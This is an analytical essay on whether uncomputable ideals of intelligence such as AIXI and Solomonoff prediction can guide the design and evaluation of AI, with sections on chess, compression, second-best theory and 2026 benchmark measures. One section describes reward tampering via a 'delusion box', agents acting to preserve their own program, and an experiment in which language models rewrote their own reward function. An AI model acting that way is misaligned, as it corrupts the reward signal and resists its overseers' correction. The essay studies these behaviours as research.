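There is still little evidence that these measures are valid. MEG falls as an agent becomes more random, but this follows almost directly from its definition, and no one has published a test on a large system. Everitt and colleagues found the same pattern in several tasks, but all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers say that a convincing study would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of areas. Empowerment has the most outside evidence, but that evidence is mixed.

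A better estimator would not have fixed the failure in the simulated shop. The error messages depended on the models' commands, so an exact calculation that counted them would also have given the weaker models credit. Counting only changes to the shop's records would remove that credit, but the tester would first have to decide which effects matter, and a measure without goals was used to avoid that decision.

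## Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide practice

Nobody can calculate Υ, run AIXI or evaluate Chollet's formula, so it is not obvious how they could help build or test an AI system. The usual answer is that people can approach an ideal without reaching it. Solomonoff called his universal prior a "gold standard" for prediction, and Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their self-predicting agents could provide a similar standard for agents that learn alongside others. This answer assumes that the closer a real agent comes to the ideal, the better, which Daoust (2024) calls the Approximation Thesis in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*.

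An ideal can also guide people who never try to approximate it. The table lists four kinds of guidance, each of which requires something different from the ideal.

| Kind of guidance | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| An upper bound | AIXI as the limit of possible intelligence | A proof that nothing can do better |
| A source of algorithms | Language model training as approximate universal compression | A way to replace the uncomputable parts and keep what made the ideal good |
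| A way to find problems by analysis | Agents that tamper with their own rewards | An argument about the ideal agent that also applies to real ones |
| A standard for measuring | Scores on Υ | A number with a small enough error to rank systems |

### Chess with unlimited computation

The best-known precedent is Claude Shannon's 1950 paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*. A perfect player is easy to describe, since it searches every line of play to the end and works backwards from the results, assuming both sides choose their best moves. Shannon estimated there were about 10^120 possible games, far too many for any machine to search. But the description made clear what a practical program had to replace. Shannon proposed looking only a few moves ahead and then estimating the value of each position, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn,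 plus some adjustments. Deep Blue still combined search with this kind of evaluation when it beat Kasparov in 1997.

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew from this the general lesson that people who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power are probably still confused about what the problem is. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. Shannon's description of a perfect player removes that confusion, although nobody can build such a player.

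The chess precedent supports intractable ideals better than uncomputable ones. Perfect chess is computable, and computers have worked out the exact value of every position with up to seven pieces, so programmers can check how often an evaluation is wrong on those positions. They can also compare two programs by having them play each other. Nobody has a similar table of true values for Υ. Shannon's ideal also shaped chess programs for decades, whereas *From AGI to ASI*, co-written by Legg and Hutter, grants that modern AI is arguably not mainly driven by the theory of AIXI.

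Richard Ngo doubts that intelligence has a simple ideal form. In *Realism about rationality* (2018), he contrasts momentum, which physicists capture in a short equation, with the evolutionary fitness of an organism. Biologists can define fitness in a sentence, but no short formula derives an antelope's fitness from its anatomy, because fitness depends on too many details of the animal and its surroundings. If intelligence is more like fitness, a definition such as Υ could be correct but of little use to someone designing an agent. This is a good reason not to expect algorithms or measurements from the definition alone. It matters less for arguments about what any agent with a certain aim would do, since those arguments do not need a formula for intelligence.

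### An upper bound without a number

*From AGI to ASI* places human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on one scale, the score Υ. It notes that this use of the score "is not literal", and it does not estimate any positions on it. The paper uses the scale to treat intelligence as a continuum that extends well beyond humans and ends at AIXI, without exact borders between the levels.

The bound holds only under certain conditions. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training procedure. Comparing it with a trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is guaranteed to do better only as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones. Narrowing the set to tasks that interest people would make the scale more relevant,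 but a strict limit would invalidate many of the theorems.

The paper compares the theory to thermodynamics, which also does not immediately provide a recipe for a modern combustion engine. But thermodynamics does set a numerical limit on efficiency. An engine that works between 800 and 300 kelvins can turn at most 1 − 300/800 = 62.5% of its heat into work, so an engineer whose engine reaches 55% knows that little is left to gain. AIXI gives no such figure for programming or medicine, so nobody can tell whether a current model is close to the limit or far below it.

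Most of the concrete limits in *From AGI to ASI* come from other fields. They include the speed of light, the energy needed to erase information, and the time needed for experiments on living things. The paper concedes that even these limits do not easily show whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing. *From AGI to ASI* also describes superintelligence by comparison with people. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

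An upper bound becomes informative when researchers simplify the ideal enough for a computer to evaluate it. In Kuhn poker, for example, Veness and colleagues knew the game and the opponent, so they could compare their agent's average reward with the best possible average and see that the agent had almost nothing left to learn. For an unknown environment, the bound exists but nobody can calculate it.

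### Prediction, compression and language models

A more ambitious claim is that the theory helps to explain why training language models works. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training lowers its log loss, the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss is also roughly the average number of bits per token that a compressor using the model needs to store the text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1/8, the compressor needs about 3 bits for that token, compared with about 1 bit if the probability is 1/2. A model with a lower loss therefore compresses text better.

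Mixtures such as Solomonoff's have a remarkable guarantee here. Suppose that one rule in the mixture has the weight w. The mixture then gives every sequence at least w times the probability that this rule gives it, so

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of the rule + log₂(1/w)

If a rule has a weight of 1/1,024 in the mixture, the mixture needs at most 10 bits more than the rule to encode a sequence, whatever the sequence's length or source. Sterkenburg (2026) gives the one-line proof in *Solomonoff Induction*. A mixture can therefore include a vast number of hypotheses and still do almost as well as the best of them on a long sequence, provided the best one has a reasonable weight.

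*From AGI to ASI* uses such ideas to describe pretraining as an approximation of universal compression with limited resources. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a large part of the internet. AIXI's design would then suggest adding explicit planning to the predictor, including search while the model works on a task. The paper leaves open how far current agent software, or further training with rewards, already does this.

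This is a reasonable explanation after the fact, but much of it does not need an uncomputable ideal. The guarantee holds for any mixture, even a mixture of ten simple rules. In 1951, before Solomonoff published his theory, Shannon connected prediction with the compression of English by having people guess the next letter of a text. Solomonoff's theory adds the idea that the same method could, in principle, extend to every computable pattern. That is some reason to think the approach has no fundamental limit, but it does not show how much data or computation any particular ability requires.

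Sterkenburg discusses a more specific attempt by Mingard and colleagues to link neural networks to the ideal. They gave one type of network random settings and looked at which functions it computed. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, with probabilities that roughly followed 2^-K̃, where K̃ is a function's complexity as estimated by a file compression method. Mingard and colleagues noted a similarity to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be significant, but sees it as evidence of one particular bias, which will suit some data and not others. Calling the bias a stand-in for the universal prior does not explain why it suits the data that people care about.

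### What an approximation loses

Solomonoff's predictions are only limit computable, so anyone who uses a program to approximate them has to act on a guess whose error is unknown. More computation does not always improve it. The predicted probability that the string x continues with a 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x). A program can approximate both parts from below, but their ratio may go up or down, as in this made-up example:

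| Computation so far | M(x1) | M(x) | Predicted probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| One day | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| One year | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.78 |

The user also needs to decide when to stop. Sterkenburg points out that if a program makes this decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, which cannot be universal. If no program can make it, it is unclear in what sense the ideal is attainable.

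No computable predictor can be universal, for the same reason that no program can compute M. A program slightly longer than the predictor can use it to generate a sequence that the predictor never learns.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2023) uses this to challenge the argument that the choice of reference machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Exact Solomonoff priors almost always converge, because each gives nonzero probability to everything the others do, but their computable approximations need not. Suppose one predictor always gives each digit a probability of 1/2, and another starts with equal confidence in that rule and in "always 0". After ten 0s, the second predictor gives another 0 a probability of more than 0.999, while the first still gives it 1/2 and will continue to do so however many 0s follow.

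A defender of approximation could accept only predictors that agree about which sequences are possible, but these would all rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, and the universal prior was meant to rule out none. Neth concludes that supporters of Solomonoff's theory cannot combine their standard replies, which are to appeal to convergence for the problem of the reference machine and to approximations for the problem of uncomputability, because the approximations may not converge.

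The loss of universality may not usually matter much in practice. The sequence that defeats a predictor is made by running that predictor and doing the opposite of what it predicts. The weather does not behave like that, although an opponent in a game might. A predictor that is not universal can still be excellent, but its success depends on how well its assumptions fit the data, and Solomonoff's theorems provide no evidence about that.

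Sterkenburg also objects that the advice to approximate the ideal excludes almost nothing. For any computable predictor, someone can build a universal machine that runs only that predictor within chosen limits of time and program length. The predictor then counts as an approximation of the Solomonoff prior for that machine. Fixing the machine beforehand prevents this, but the choice of machine then determines which predictors are excluded, and the reasons for that choice are reasons for preferring one bias to another.

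Without such reasons, Sterkenburg finds little left except the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and asks, "did we need all this math for that?" The question is a little harsh, since the mathematics does show how little a mixture's predictions suffer from including many hypotheses. But even someone content with an uncomputable ideal has simpler options, such as an average over all computable probability rules. This average is also guaranteed to learn any computable pattern, and it avoids the programs that stop partway through a sequence and complicate Solomonoff's version.

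### Closer in one respect, worse overall

Even if someone could measure exactly how far an agent is from AIXI, reducing that distance might make the agent worse. "The General Theory of Second Best", published in 1956 by the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, shows that when one condition for an optimum cannot be met, satisfying the remaining conditions may no longer be the best choice.

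Daoust illustrates the theorem with someone who wants the best combination of apples, bananas and cherries. Their welfare is ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are the amounts of each fruit, and an equation limits which combinations are possible. The best amounts are 0.577, 0.668 and 0.668, which give a welfare of about 1.218 and satisfy two equations describing the ideal balance between the fruits. Daoust then adds a constraint that makes the first of these two equations impossible to satisfy. The best amounts are now 0.328, 0.626 and 0.946, with a welfare of about 1.108. They violate the second equation too, so someone who insisted on satisfying it would end up with less welfare.

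According to Daoust, such problems are likely when quantities work better together, can replace each other or partly cancel each other out. An agent's abilities often interact in these ways. AIXI plans to the last round, which makes sense because its predictions are as good as they can be. If an agent that uses less computation predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets a two-step forecast entirely right 81% of the time, but a 20-step forecast only 12% of the time. This agent may do better by planning only a few steps ahead, although a longer plan would make it more like AIXI.

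The random actions of MC-AIXI-CTW are a real example of this. The program could not plan as far ahead as AIXI does, so its designers compensated by adding random actions, a second departure from AIXI, which does not need them.

Daoust notes that "approximating an ideal" is also ambiguous. It can mean matching the ideal agent's features or getting a result of nearly the same value. Getting a better result is an improvement by definition, but a designer can't tell from this what to build. A designer could instead try to match more of AIXI's features, but this may not improve the result.

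*Assessing ideal theories* (Wiens, 2016) considers the same theorem in political philosophy, where people argue about whether real reforms should aim at a perfectly just society. It concludes that the theorem does not defeat this approach in general, but does require supporters of ideals to analyse causes and compare alternatives. For an AI designer, this means testing an approximation of AIXI against rival programs. Designers can still use AIXI to find programs to try, but they have to justify their choice with the test results.

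### Putting the limits into the definition

Some researchers think that a definition of intelligence should account for limited resources from the start. Herbert Simon made a similar proposal for economics in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted to replace the perfectly rational "economic man" with a decision-maker who has only the information and computing capacity that real organisms have.

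*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". AIXI lacks knowledge of its environment but never runs short of computation, so it does not meet this definition. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as separate from intelligence, as in their example of the clever rat with a small brain. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang attributes objections like theirs to the view that intelligence means optimisation, under which a shortage of knowledge or resources is merely a nuisance. Wang holds that intelligence is necessary because systems must cope with such shortages.

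Crosby and Shevlin (2020) agree with Wang that definitions like AIXI focus too much on solving tasks, but suggest that a definition should still refer in some way to what a system can do. This seems right, because a system that constantly adapted to scarcity without achieving anything would be a strange example of intelligence.

Stuart Russell's concept of bounded optimality keeps success as the standard but fixes the machine. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, explains that he wanted a definition that "would necessarily have a solution". A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must do best in the environments for which its designers intend it. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, write this as

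π* = arg max Σ p(q) × V(π, q), over all policies π that machine M can run

Here q is an environment, p(q) is its probability and V(π, q) is the value of the result. The machine gets a fixed amount of time in each round, such as 0.01 seconds, and takes a default action if its program has not chosen one by then. A sophisticated program that always misses the time limit can therefore score lower than a crude one that meets it. Orseau and Ring note that an agent built to AIXI's definition would compute forever and never act.

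Bounded optimality also avoids the second-best problem, because it compares only programs the machine can run. A change that makes a program more like AIXI but too slow counts as a loss.

The best program is hard to find. Even if programs can be only 1,000 bits long, there are 2^1000 of them, or about 10^301. The definition also requires someone to choose the environments and their probabilities. Orseau and Ring combine Russell's idea with Υ by using a universal prior for p, and acknowledge that this definition is uncomputable, although the agent it picks out is computable. Bounded optimality therefore gives designers a target that can exist, but evaluators cannot use it as a score because nobody can calculate how far a given program is from the best one.

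### An agent that takes over its own rewards

Ideal agents have been most useful in analysis that does not require approximating them. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents like AIXI would do if they could control their own inputs. They imagined a "delusion box", a device between the world and the agent that the agent can program to change what it observes, including its reward.

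A reward-seeking agent will use the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it gives to this, and let r be the average reward that it can earn without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it uses the box, it can expect at least P × 1. If it does not, it can expect at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, even if it assumes a perfect reward whenever the box does not exist. Using the box is therefore better as soon as

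P > 1 / (2 − r)

If the agent can earn 0.5 honestly, it will use the box when P exceeds 2/3. If it can earn 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. Higher honest rewards can delay the tampering, but they prevent it only if the agent already earns the maximum.

Ring and Orseau considered three other aims. An agent whose goal is defined in terms of its observations will use the box to produce the right observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal without it. An agent that wants to predict its observations will use the box to make them easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid using the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

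Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent that already controls its rewards can lose them only if something alters its program. They argue that, under certain conditions, the best policy for such an agent is the same as for an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own program.

When an ordinary robot cheats, its designers may hope that a more intelligent robot would understand what they really wanted. Idealising the agent as a perfect planner removes this hope, since its cheating then follows from its aim and not from a mistake. Ring and Orseau note that only uncomputable agents can be guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes them useful for studying the limits of computable ones. But the argument about the threshold does not use any value of K. It works for any prior under which the agent becomes confident enough that the box exists,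 so uncomputability does not weaken it.

Others had raised similar concerns without a formal model of the box. Hutter warned in 2003 that an intelligent agent might manipulate the people who reward it, and *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would take control of its reward channel. The formal model let researchers compare different aims and look for remedies. Hibbard proposes defining an agent's utility in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations, so that the agent gains nothing by deceiving its own sensors. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* notes that this requires an accurate model, but that an agent without one would have more basic problems, such as using objects for the wrong purpose.

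The main doubt is whether the argument applies to trained systems. A model that learned from rewards does not necessarily try to maximise them, just as people do not necessarily try to maximise the number of their descendants. Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained language models in a series of environments that rewarded increasingly serious forms of cheating. In a small share of later trials, the models rewrote their own reward function, which the training had not included. So language models can behave as Ring and Orseau described. The experiment does not show that this is likely without such training, and the idealised argument cannot show it either.

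### What evaluators measure in 2026

If the formal definitions worked as standards for measuring, one would expect them to appear in the most widely used measures of AI progress. One of these is the time horizon of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take skilled people from about a second to many hours. For each model, they fitted a curve of the form

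P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time people need for a task, b determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is 2 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of 8-hour tasks.

Combined benchmark indices are another common measure. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chooses them to fit the published scores:

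expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Two models' ratings can be compared even if nobody has tested both models on the same benchmark, provided that other models and benchmarks connect them. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler measure, a weighted average of scores on a fixed set of benchmarks.

| Measure | How it sets difficulty or weight | What a score depends on |
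|---|---|---|
| Υ | 2^-K for each environment | The reference machine |
| C-test | Kt of each letter series | The reference machine |
| METR's time horizon | The time that skilled people need | The choice of tasks and people |
| Epoch's index | A statistical fit to many models' scores | The benchmarks and models included |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Weights that the company chooses | The benchmarks and weights |

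None of the three practical measures uses Kolmogorov complexity, the universal prior or AIXI. The curves of METR and Epoch resemble those of item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. METR's curve resembles the C-test in one respect, which is that both put tasks on a scale of effort. Kt is roughly the logarithm of the time a blind search needs to find a solution, while METR's curve depends on the logarithm of the time a person needs. But METR measures effort by paying people to do the tasks, so it can estimate the error and does not have to find the shortest program.

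The practical measures have their own weaknesses. A time horizon based on software tasks may not apply to law or nursing, and it becomes very uncertain once a model can do nearly all the tasks. An index reflects only the abilities its benchmarks test. The formal theory helps explain why these problems are hard to avoid. Hibbard's results imply that a useful score has to give some tasks more weight than others, and the choice of tasks affects METR's results much as the choice of reference machine affects Υ. The theory does not specify which tasks to choose, so evaluators have to justify their choice by what they want to know, such as whether a model could do a software engineer's job.

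Chollet's definition is the closest to an exception, because it probably influenced the design of the ARC puzzles. But nobody has calculated its terms for a real system. Even *From AGI to ASI* does not try to estimate Υ in its forecast. It multiplies yearly improvements in hardware (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithms (3 times), and rounds the result down to tenfold annual growth in effective computing power. To relate computing power to abilities, it recommends scaling laws and the method of Ho and colleagues. In the one case where a formal measure and a practical index were compared directly, Hernández-Orallo used Epoch's index to check the new C-test, rather than the reverse.
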